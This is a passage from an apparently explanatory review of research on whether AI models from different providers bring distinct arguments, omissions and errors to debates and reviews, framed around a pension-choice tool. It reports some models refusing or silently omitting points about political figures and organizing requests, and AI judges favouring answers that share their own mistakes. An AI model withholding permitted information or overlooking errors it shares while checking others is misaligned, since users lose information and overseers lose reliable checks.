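| Model | No strong overlap with the other four | No equivalent in the other four |
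|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 9.1% | 63.7% |
| Claude | 7.0% | 50.6% |
| GPT | 6.2% | 50.2% |
| DeepSeek | 2.8% | 44.8% |
| Gemini | 1.6% | 38.1% |

The models often gave different versions of the same reason but seldom raised one on a different subject. They already agreed on the main argument in these debates, so a new provider might contribute more in other debates. A second model also has more room to add reasons than a fifth does.

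The instructions a model receives may matter more than its provider. In a third test, each model wrote an essay from the perspective of one of the human writers, using a short profile of that person's background, tone and main argument. When the five models all wrote as the same person, 6.8% of their reasons were unique. When one model wrote as several different people, an average of 18.4% were. The comparison is uneven because a shared profile naturally makes the models' reasons more similar, but the result is still a reason to try varied personas on one model before adding a second provider.

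In the part of the study closest to a two-sided debate, each model supplied one essay strongly in favor and one strongly against for each of 26 yes-or-no questions. Between essays on opposite sides, 12.7% of the models' reasons matched, compared with 6.5% for human writers. For each question, 20 of the 25 opposing pairs of AI essays came from two different providers. On whether to allow doping in sport, an essay in favor argued that testing benefits wealthy athletes and nations, who can afford drugs that evade it. An essay against argued that legal doping would benefit wealthy nations with better drugs. Both points are reasonable, but they both concern unequal wealth, so a reader of the two essays gets the same consideration twice.

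### Whether rare arguments are worth having

The researchers caution that they measured variety, not quality or accuracy, so a more distinctive argument isn't necessarily a better one. In the cleanliness debate, one writer argued that true peace comes from accepting life's messiness, but few readers would need that argument to decide how often to wash. For a pension debate, this is another reason to weight the reference list by importance, because a debate that omits ten eccentric points may serve the user better than one that never mentions the spouse.

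Automatic evaluators are a poor way to decide which rare arguments to keep. The researchers tested six, including AI judges and reward models. Reward models learn to predict human preferences, and their scores are often used in post-training. The researchers compared essays whose main argument appeared elsewhere in the same debate with essays whose main argument was unique. All six evaluators favored the common arguments, in 59% to 75% of debates depending on the evaluator and on whether people or models wrote the essays. The lowest figure wasn't statistically significant.

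Some of that preference may be sound, since an argument may be common because it is strong. But a developer who generates several drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to discard unusual points, whichever provider's model produced them. Training on such scores could also make the models more alike.

### How similar their answers are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) compared many more models in *Artificial Hivemind*, but with a cruder measure. They tested over 70 models, 25 of them in detail, on 100 open-ended requests adapted from real conversations. Each model answered every request 50 times, and a program scored pairs of answers for similarity of meaning, with a maximum score of 1.

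Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese provider, and GPT-4o, from an American one, reached 0.81. Both used several of the same phrases to advertise a range of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data or training on other models' output may explain this, but they didn't test either explanation. They warn that a group of models may not be diverse if its members' training overlaps.

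Those similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers with different ideas would score. Jiang and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, but note that this isn't a matched baseline, since most of the pairs answer unrelated requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) provides a stricter baseline from the same data by comparing answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 when a model sorted the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering program did. Models from two providers could therefore average 0.71 even if they seldom had the same idea.

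Some convergence remains. Between 20% and 32% of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, and the same-request pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often. In fresh answers from 15 models by three providers, 80.5% of the metaphors for time included a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but gave up when they suspected most submissions were AI-written. *Argument Collapse* is stronger evidence about convergence because it matches individual arguments and has human answers to the same questions.

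### Shared political leanings

Models from different providers also tend to lean the same way politically. In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) combined 212 political issues with 1,000 templates taken from real writing requests, such as "write a blog about". They gave the resulting prompts to eight models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and GPT-4o mini). The larger Llama model, one of the eight, then classified the stance of every answer. On at least 70% of the issues, each model took one stance in at least half its answers, even though the prompts were neutral.

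The researchers compared pairs of models using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when both models take each stance at the same rate and 1 when they have no stance in common. The largest average for any pair was 0.02. On a single issue, that is roughly the difference between a model that writes favorably half the time and one that does so two thirds of the time. On 17 of the 20 issues with matching data on US voters, the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans. In the published version, Röttger and colleagues (2026) found very similar biases across ten models.

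The training data may be one cause. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites work by Ceron and colleagues, who examined English training data and classified most of its political content as left-leaning. The size of the measured biases could also depend on the method, since *Templated or fully Synthetic?* (2026) reports that prompts written entirely by a model estimate stance more accurately than templates do.

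Two models that share a stance may still give different reasons for it, and a debate assigns the stances anyway. But Röttger and colleagues also found that the stronger a model's default stance, the harder it is to make the model write the opposite. If both providers' models have the same default stance, the opposing side may be argued weakly whichever model is assigned to it.

### Omissions specific to one provider or country

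Other research finds clear differences between providers. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked models to describe prominent political figures in six languages. The moral judgments in the answers differed between models from different parts of the world, and models from American providers also differed from one another on progressive values. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) tested models on Swiss referendum questions. Grok and Mistral tended to vote no on both progressive and conservative proposals, while the other models voted no about half the time.

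These findings are compatible with a broadly shared leaning, since models can agree on most issues and differ on a few. In *IssueBench*, the models differed most on two issues, both about Chinese politics. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions in China, whereas the others were critical. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, found that a model's country of origin also helped predict its bias on US governance and foreign policy.

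In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) studied omissions directly. They analyzed 156,486 answers from 14 model configurations to the request "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when the person was Chinese. DeepSeek, for example, declined to describe the dissident Liu Xiaobo. Two Russian models refused most often when the person was Russian. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when the person was from the United States or another developed country.

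Noels and colleagues also counted silent omissions, which are less visible to users than refusals. A model made a silent omission when it left out an accusation or achievement that at least 80% of the models mentioned. Baidu's model seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often omitted such points. The evidence on silent omissions is thinner, because the models agreed on an accusation or achievement related to crime for only 9 of 57 Chinese-born figures. It is also thinner because models with many omissions tended to write shorter answers.

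An omission counts only if most of the other models mentioned the point, so a model from another provider would usually supply it. The method therefore can't detect points that all the models leave out, and it can't show how common provider-specific omissions are compared with shared ones.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the subject by giving ten models the same political requests set in China, a foreign country or a fictional place. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the setting was China. Asking for help with organizing people increased refusals more than the request's political slant did, even when the request was for a peaceful gathering in support of the government. Chinese rules require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, but the experiments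 can't show that the rules caused the refusals. The gap between settings also appeared in models with downloadable weights, so self-hosting such a model may not remove it.

Suppose a user is deciding whether to take a job with a labor-rights group in Shenzhen. Two copies of a Chinese model might both avoid mentioning how the authorities treat labor organizers, which could be the most important risk. An American or European model would probably raise it. Gemini's refusals about Western politicians suggest that a Chinese model can also raise points that a Western model would avoid.

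These policy gaps are the kind of blind spot that a second provider is most likely to fix. The user's health could be one in the pension debate, but research on political topics can't show whether providers differ in how readily their models discuss a user's life expectancy. The developer can find out by asking each candidate model how a serious illness would change the choice. If only one answers plainly, that model should argue for the lump sum, because poor health strengthens the case for it.

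## Whether models from different providers make the same mistakes

An uncorrected false statement can mislead the user as badly as an omission. If a model wrongly states that the annuity rises with inflation, a second copy is unlikely to catch the error. A model from another provider may catch it, but only if the two models' errors are reasonably independent.

### What "independent" can mean

People call two models independent because they come from different providers, were built on different base models, were trained on different data, or get different questions wrong. For a debate, it matters whether the models get different questions wrong, and coming from different providers is weak evidence that they do.

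Two brands can share a base model because some providers publish their models' weights, which other groups download and train further. A provider can also train its model on text written by another provider's model, which is called distillation. University researchers did both to make Vicuna, a chatbot released in 2023. They trained Meta's LLaMA on conversations that people had had with OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) cites Vicuna as an example of training on another model's text. In a debate between Vicuna and ChatGPT, the user would have seen two brands, but Vicuna would have learned much of its way of answering from ChatGPT.

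Links between models from different providers aren't always public. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that Writer's Palmyra X V3 and Google's text-unicorn gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. The researchers knew of no public statement connecting the two models. Two closely related Llama models from Meta agreed slightly less, on 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

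Training data is even harder to compare, because most providers don't publish it. But a developer can always compare the models' errors directly. Two models fail independently if knowing that one got a question wrong doesn't help predict whether the other did.

### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers tested a similar assumption forty years ago. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes the majority output. If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million.

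For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a missile-defense program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. They then ran every program on a million random inputs. Six programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 127 expected if programs with those failure rates had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

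In a preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. One of these faults was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would probably do little to reduce shared faults.

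In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake, using the circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

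Changing the coding tool, which usually also meant changing the provider, reduced shared mistakes only a little. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of same-tool pairs and 55% of different-tool pairs. A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, largely by removing mistakes that only one program made.

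The AI experiment used a single specification, but a broader study had similar results. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the improvement possible if their failures had been independent. When all the programs in a group came from one model, the figure was below 30%. Mixing models therefore helped, but much less than independent failures would have.

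### How often two models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often models choose the same wrong answer, using more than 350 models. If two models both miss a question with four options, and each picks randomly among the three wrong ones, they will match a third of the time. Across 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time. Across 349 models on a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

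The researchers estimated that on HELM, having the same developer raised the matching rate by about 2 percentage points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 13.5 points more often than two average models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the estimated increases were 5 points for the same difference in accuracy, 6.6 for a shared developer, and 7.6 for a shared base architecture. Someone who picks the two strongest models on the market may therefore get a pair whose errors are unusually similar.

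These figures probably overstate how much the models share false beliefs. The chance rate assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting, but test writers try to include plausible ones, which would attract people too. Answer keys also contain errors. When the key is wrong, two models that give the right answer count as making the same mistake. This affects accurate models most because they make few real errors, and it could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared mistakes.

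Goel and colleagues built a measure that corrects for another problem, which is that accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Two independent models with 90% accuracy are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions, while two with 50% accuracy are so on only 50%. The measure, called CAPA, is

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. If p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, then c_obs is the sum of p₁(o) · p₂(o) over the options, averaged over all questions. The agreement expected by chance is

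c_exp = p̄₁ · p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · average of 1/(n − 1),

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option and n is the number of options. Suppose every question has four options and both models give the correct one a probability of 0.7 on average. Chance agreement is 0.49 + 0.09/3, or 0.52. If the observed agreement is 0.64, κ is 0.12/0.48, or 0.25. A value of 0 means that the models agree no more than their accuracy predicts, and 1 means complete agreement.

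Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers, which limits the effect of shared base models and distillation. Similarity rose with accuracy on both sets of questions. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that post-training contributes. The researchers call their analysis of causes preliminary.

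In the same study, nine AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's written answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model got more of the multiple-choice versions right (51%, compared with 41%). A third model that checks a debate for errors could therefore overlook the ones it shares with the advocates.

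### Newer models

Those two studies tested older models, but recent measurements are similar. The table gives error correlations from three 2026 studies. Chen tested 15 models from nine providers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, models chose the better of two answers, and its same-provider figure covers only Google's Gemini models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, small models made rough numerical estimates.

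| Task | Same model, sampled twice | Same provider or family | Different providers or models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed benchmarks (Chen) | – | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Harder benchmark (Chen) | – | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Choosing the better answer (*Agreement Overstates Evidence*) | – | – | 0.42 |
| Choosing the better answer, Gemini only | – | 0.40 | – |
| Rough estimates (*Shared Item-Level Error*) | 0.91 | – | 0.59 |

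In the estimation study, models from the same family weren't distinguishably more alike than models from different families. The large drop, from 0.91 to 0.59, comes from switching to any different model. Replacing one copy with another model from the same provider may therefore bring much of the available benefit on factual errors, with less trouble over contracts and privacy than adding a second provider.

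Larger panels share errors too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were all wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item in total. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right and the best single model got 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. A debate could do better than a vote in such cases, because a model with the right answer can explain it. But the developer would have to include that model without knowing in advance which one it is.

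The overlap is even stronger in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable. If every forecaster sensibly gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they are all off by the same amount.

By contrast, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the error scores of Claude and Gemini, the two best models, on 62 tasks, while the weaker models' scores correlated at about 0.90. The 95% interval for the 0.12 figure is roughly −0.13 to 0.36, so Claude's and Gemini's errors were clearly less alike than in the forecasting study. A particular pair can be much more independent than the average pair, but only testing that pair can show whether it is.

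### When two models accept the same false claim

Lower error correlation is useful only if fewer errors get past both models. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured this directly in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They tested 15 models with downloadable weights, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, from five families (Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J). The models judged fixed claims from five datasets, which covered simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one text implies another, and whether a film review is positive.

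For each claim, the researchers recorded the probability that the model would answer "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that use the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while reading) to predict whether a claim is true. A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false claims, and a logistic probe applies logistic regression to the same activations. The researchers define *false agreement* as the share of false claims that both models accept.

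| Probe and measure | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean: error correlation | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Mass-mean: false agreement | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic: error correlation | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Logistic: false agreement | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors on both probes but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim. The joint miss formula explains why, if a "miss" means accepting a false claim instead of missing a consideration. Correlation accounts for only about half of the cases where both models accept a false claim, and the rest are expected by chance given the models' error rates.

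Part of the result in the table's last row is an artifact, because two of the families had only one model each. Those models appeared only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them, false agreement with logistic probes was 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs. With mass-mean probes, the overlap due to correlation fell from 4.9% of false claims in same-family pairs to 3.8% in mixed pairs, while the overlap expected by chance rose slightly, from 4.9% to 5.1%. The resulting reduction in total overlap, about one percentage point, was no longer significant among models of similar size.

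Individual pairs differed far more, from 0.5% to 29%. On the questions about passages, the least correlated pair had a false agreement rate of 12.8%, about twice the best pair's 6.3%, because its models were less accurate. A developer who wants fewer uncorrected errors should therefore compare pairs by how often both models accept a false claim, rather than by family or correlation.

The family comparison used the probes rather than the models' text, which is an important limit when applying it to debates. With cutoffs set so that both methods accepted the same number of claims, false agreement was 13.3% for text answers and 9.1% for mass-mean probes, because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were about as correlated as those of the text answers (0.28 and 0.25), so changing families may have a similar effect in text, but the study doesn't show that. The models also answered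 directly, whereas many current models reason in text first.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Someone who sets up a debate usually has no list of correct answers, so Gorbett and colleagues devised a test that uses pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Each model judges each claim separately. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they share at least one error, which researchers can count without knowing which claim is true.

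A model can accept a false claim in two ways. It can accept both claims in the pair (A), or it can accept the false one and reject the true one, which the researchers call a flip (F). With subscripts for the two models, false agreement is the sum

P(A₁, A₂) + P(A₁, F₂) + P(F₁, A₂) + P(F₁, F₂).

The test counts only the pairs where both models accept both the true and the false claim, so it gives a minimum for the rate of false agreement. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in ten. In six of those ten, both also accept the true claim. The rate of false agreement is 10%, but the test detects only 6%.

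The test can't detect a shared flip, because two models that confidently accept the falsehood and reject the truth look exactly like two models that are right. If both pension advocates accept "this annuity rises with inflation" and reject "this annuity doesn't rise with inflation", they pass even if the annuity doesn't rise. Gorbett and colleagues prove that no analysis of the verdicts can detect a shared flip without some assumption about which claims are true. Flips also become more common when a model answers more consistently, so the test may find fewer shared errors in better models.

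The test detected 71% to 98% of false agreements in the text answers, depending on the dataset. Much of that success came from the models' tendency to answer "Yes". Correcting for this tendency lowered the range to 30% to 78%.

The pairs of claims also need careful wording. "The lump sum is better for this couple" and "the annuity is better for this couple" are both false if a mixture is best, even though they look like opposites. Two models that reject both may therefore be right, although a model that accepts both has contradicted itself. Pairs in which both claims can be true are worse, because accepting both is then not an error.

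The researchers also looked for individual shared errors among claims that both models accepted but at least one accepted with little confidence. Of the tenth accepted with the least confidence, 23% were false, compared with 10% of a random selection. This method requires access to a model's activations, which rules out most commercial chatbots, and the probes must first be trained on claims with known answers.

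### An auditor from another family

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a system closer to a debate. They gave every model the same evidence passages for each of 300 real-world claims. Some models judged the claims alone. In a setup called a Tribunal, two models proposed quotations for or against a claim, and an auditor then read each quotation without knowing what the proposers thought it showed. If the auditor read it the same way, software could issue a verdict. Otherwise, the Tribunal usually abstained.

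The researchers expected an auditor from another model family to catch more of the proposers' errors. The proposers were copies of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the auditor was either another copy or a similarly large Gemma model from Google. The comparison covered claims that the Qwen model had misjudged on its own and on which the Tribunal issued a verdict. The Tribunal got 32 of 59 verdicts wrong (54%) with the Gemma auditor and 24 of 52 (46%) with the Qwen auditor. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the results don't suggest that an auditor from another family helped.

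The two large models made very similar mistakes. When each acted as a single judge, the overlap between their errors scored 0.78, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected from accuracy alone and 1 is complete overlap. They gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims that both missed. The overlap was lower, at 0.52, between the large Qwen model and a smaller one with 9 billion parameters.

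The overlap between the large Qwen and Gemma models' mistakes seems to come more from a shared strictness about evidence than from false beliefs about the world. For example, one claim named two men and said they had received eight months in jail for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence described the crime and the sentence but didn't name the men. Both large models answered that there wasn't enough information, while the small Qwen model judged the claim supported, which matched the official answer. The large Qwen model answered that there wasn't enough information on 151 of the 300 claims, and the small one did so on 93.

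The setup may partly explain that strictness. The researchers had developed the instructions with the small model, ran compressed versions of all the models with reasoning switched off, and tested each arrangement only once. But a pension debate could have the same problem, since two cautious models might both decline to estimate what the spouse would live on because the user hadn't stated the spouse's income.

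The large Qwen model improved most when paired with a smaller model from the same family. With the small model as auditor, replacing the large model's verdicts with the Tribunal's raised the number of correct answers from 156 to 186. But the small model also got 186 right when it judged alone, so the simplest improvement was to use the more accurate model for the task.

### From fixed questions to missing considerations

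These results apply most directly to false statements that come up in a debate. With the probes in Gorbett and colleagues' study, the less accurate model in a pair rejected only about two fifths of the false claims that the more accurate one accepted. An advocate's incentive to find its opponent's mistakes may raise that share, but it can't help with a false claim that both models accept.

The results are much weaker evidence about omissions, because a fixed question brings up the subject for the model. Two models could both answer correctly about survivor benefits and still leave the spouse out of the debate. Fixed questions therefore mainly reveal knowledge gaps and miss recall gaps. They also miss framing gaps, because they give every model the same framing.

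Error correlations on fixed questions are also a poor substitute for measuring what models omit. Two models that learned from similar text may share both false beliefs and habits about what to mention first, but none of these studies measured both in the same models. The figures in *Argument Collapse* are consistent with a correlation of anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.75 between different providers' omissions. That range includes most of the error correlations reported here, so it doesn't show whether models that make the same errors also tend to omit the same points.

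The closest thing to an omission in these experiments is the angle that more than one of Knight and Leveson's programmers overlooked. Nobody had given them a list of possible cases. An advocate that has to think of considerations for itself is in a similar position, which is a reason to expect models to omit the same considerations even if they seldom make the same errors on a multiple-choice test.

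A developer choosing two models should therefore test them in two ways. The first is to ask both models to judge true and false statements about pensions, based on the scheme's own rules, and count the false ones that both accept. The second is to ask both the same neutral, open question and count the items on the reference list that both leave out. If the best pair differs between the tests, the developer should give more weight to the open question, because the user or a counsellor can check a false statement in the transcript but not a consideration that both models left out.

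## Whether mixed-model debates and reviews do better

A developer who replaces one advocate in a pension debate with another provider's model may find that the new debate covers the surviving spouse, which the old one missed. This could be because the two models raise different points, so the developer needs both, or because the new model is better and two copies of it would cover as much. To tell which, a study has to compare the mixed pair with two copies of *each* model, and few do.

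Most of the research also concerns debates in which agents answer a question, read one another's answers and revise toward agreement, and researchers score the group's final answer. Advocates arguing before a user instead hold fixed sides, and Carro and colleagues did not let theirs concede. Such an advocate can't adopt a better answer from its opponent, but it also can't drop a good point to join the majority. The user sees everything both sides wrote.

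### Gains from a more able model

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, designed panels that separate the two explanations. Three agents answered a mathematics problem separately, then revised their answers over four rounds after reading each other's full responses. For each pair of models, the researchers tested three copies of the first, three copies of the second, and a mixed panel with two copies of the first and one of the second. They defined the gain as the change in accuracy of the mixed panel's two copies of the first model after the first exchange, minus the change in the panel made up only of that model. Subtracting this removes any improvement that comes merely from a second attempt.

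In three of the nine pairings, the added model was less accurate than the model it joined, and the average gain was 0.5 percentage points. In the other six it was more accurate, and the average gain was 9.6 points. The researchers found that the gains closely followed a simple formula:

gain ≈ κ · A⁺ · ρ.

A⁺ is the added model's accuracy advantage, or zero if it has none. The acceptance rate ρ is how often an agent that starts out wrong switches to the right answer when the added model starts out right. The scaling factor κ was about 1.1. The table shows five of the pairings.

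| Two copies of | Added model | Advantage (points) | Acceptance rate | Advantage × acceptance | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | GPT-OSS-120B | +36.0 | 71% | 25.6 | +28.2 |
| Llama 1B | Gemma 2B | +23.3 | 18% | 4.2 | +5.0 |
| Qwen 72B | GPT-OSS-120B | +14.7 | 63% | 9.3 | +11.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | +3.5 | 83% | 2.9 | +4.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4.1 | −3.5 | 33% | 0 | −0.1 |

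The last two rows contain the same two models in opposite roles, but only the weaker model's copies improved. If the difference between the models were enough to produce the gains, both rows should show a gain.

The formula fits closely partly because of simple arithmetic. Suppose the added model solves everything the others solve and another 20% of the problems. The others can then improve only on that 20%, and if they accept the right answer 60% of the time, they gain 12 points by definition. Nilayam and colleagues therefore tested the formula on new pairings without refitting it. They kept two copies of a small Qwen model and changed only the third agent. With a Gemma model that was 9.1 points more accurate, the copies gained 7.9 points, compared with a predicted 6.6. With GPT-OSS-120B, which was 21.5 points more accurate, they gained 16.9, compared with a predicted 15.1. The acceptance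 rate was about the same with both.

A better model from the same family also helped. When the researchers added a large Qwen model with a 7.1-point advantage, the small Qwen copies gained 3.4 points. They gained more from Gemma, but Gemma had a larger advantage, and the difference in acceptance rates could be due to chance.

If the gain comes from a better model, the developer could use that model alone. The added model had an advantage in nine of the extended study's pairings. In those nine, a full mixed debate used a median of 62 times as many tokens as asking the stronger model once. Even in the debate's best round, chosen afterwards, the majority answer beat the stronger model's single answer in only three. The equivalent for the pension debate is to have the stronger model argue both sides, and a mixed pair should have to outperform that before anyone claims a benefit from mixing.

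These experiments used mathematics problems with one right answer, and several pairings shared a model. The researchers also tried 300 questions that required combining several facts. On these, the added Qwen model was 10.8 points less accurate than the two Gemma copies. The copies accepted its correct answers 62.5% of the time but also abandoned correct answers of their own. The two effects nearly cancelled out, for a net gain of 1.2 points.

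### Correct answers that a group discards

That last result is more encouraging than it seems for a debate held in front of a user. The weaker model supplied correct answers that the stronger one lacked, but the group lost the benefit because its members also copied the weaker model's mistakes. When the sides are fixed, everything each advocate writes stays in the transcript, so a better guide to such a debate is how often at least one participant has the right answer.

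In the panel with two copies of GPT-4.1 and one of Gemini 2.5 Flash, at least one agent started with the right answer on 87.2% of the problems, compared with 79.7% for the Gemini agent alone and an average of 77.1% for the GPT-4.1 copies. By the last round, at least one agent had the right answer on only 83.9%, because agents had given up correct answers to agree with the others. In the panel with GPT-OSS-120B and two much weaker Llama copies, at least one agent was right on 82.5% of the problems, only two points above GPT-OSS-120B's own 80.4%.

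Models of similar ability therefore seem to help each other more when they don't have to agree. The researchers don't report the same figure for a panel of three, so some of the 87.2% may come from differences between the two GPT-4.1 copies.

Nilayam and colleagues report that when three copies of Gemma had identical instructions and a temperature of 0, at least one started with the right answer on 67.8% of the problems, the same as a single copy's accuracy. That share rose to 70.0% when they instructed one copy to be careful, one to be critical and one to be concise, and set their temperatures to 0, 0.3 and 0.7. But the debate didn't make use of the extra correct answers. Majority accuracy peaked at 63.7%, compared with 67.9% for the identical copies. The small rise is consistent with the limited effects of personas and temperature on one model. The lower majority accuracy is much less of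 a concern for advocates that never vote.

Discussion can reduce variety even when the models differ. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) compared debate with voting on tasks that call for new ideas. Debate produced a narrower range of ideas than voting across repeated sessions, even when the five agents came from five model families. A developer can avoid some of this narrowing by having both advocates write their opening statements before reading each other's, and by showing the user those openings unedited.

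Correct answers are only a rough measure of how well a debate raises relevant considerations. When two agents give different answers to a mathematics problem, the user still has to work out which is right, whereas a user can start thinking about the spouse as soon as one advocate mentions them. A mixed pair may therefore help more with considerations than with answers, but the experiments didn't measure that.

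### Where mixed groups beat uniform ones

Two studies found that discussion improved the forecasts of mixed groups but not those of groups made up of copies of one model. In the first, Schneider and Schramm had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro forecast the 202 questions on which giving identical copies separate information had not helped. In each group, three agents made forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. Mixed groups had one agent from each model. Uniform groups had three copies of one model, and the researchers rotated the model from question to question.

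The table shows log loss, which is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the group gave to what actually happened. Lower is better.

| Group | Information | Before discussion | After discussion | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Mixed | Separate | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Uniform | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Uniform | Separate | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

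The statistically significant improvement is about 4%. In terms of probability, the typical forecast (the geometric mean) gave the actual outcome a 61.8% chance instead of 60.6%. Schneider and Schramm did not adjust for testing four kinds of group, and the p-value of 0.017 would narrowly miss the strictest common threshold for four tests, 0.0125.

The models also differed in ability. With shared information, the uniform groups' log loss before discussion (lower is better) was 0.437 for Claude, 0.485 for GPT-5 and 0.651 for Gemini. The groups forecast different questions, so the ranking is uncertain, but with a gap that large, weaker forecasts could improve by moving toward better ones. Groups of three Gemini copies had no better forecaster to learn from, and they did worst after discussion. The study can't show whether the mixed groups benefited from new reasons or from the better models'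 judgment.

In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) adapted an experiment that had worked with people. They put Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite in a simulated chat room, where the models exchanged messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds and tried to agree. The researchers compared each group's consensus with the average of its members' initial answers.

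In Study 1, the models estimated the number of small plastic disks in a jar from 14 photographs. Discussion reduced the typical error from a factor of about 2.8 to about 2.5. Showing the models one another's numbers without discussion helped less. In Study 2, they rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, which had selected half for oral presentation and rejected the other half. Mixed groups again did better after discussion.

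The researchers repeated both studies with three copies of each model, using 20 of the papers in Study 2. After discussion, none of the three models did significantly better than the average of its copies' initial answers. In Study 1, a Bayesian analysis favored no effect over an effect too small to detect. Since the procedure and number of agents stayed the same, this is good evidence that mixed groups gain more from discussion than uniform ones.

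It isn't evidence that a mixed group beats its best model. Gemini's average initial answer was more accurate than the mixed groups' consensus in Study 1, as was Claude's in Study 2. In Study 4, which had no uniform groups, the models forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup. The mixed groups did about as well as the prediction market Polymarket, even though the models had no information from the year before the tournament. Gemini alone did better than the groups. A consensus moving toward its best member's answer could also explain these results, since it would beat the group's average without any member contributing a new idea.

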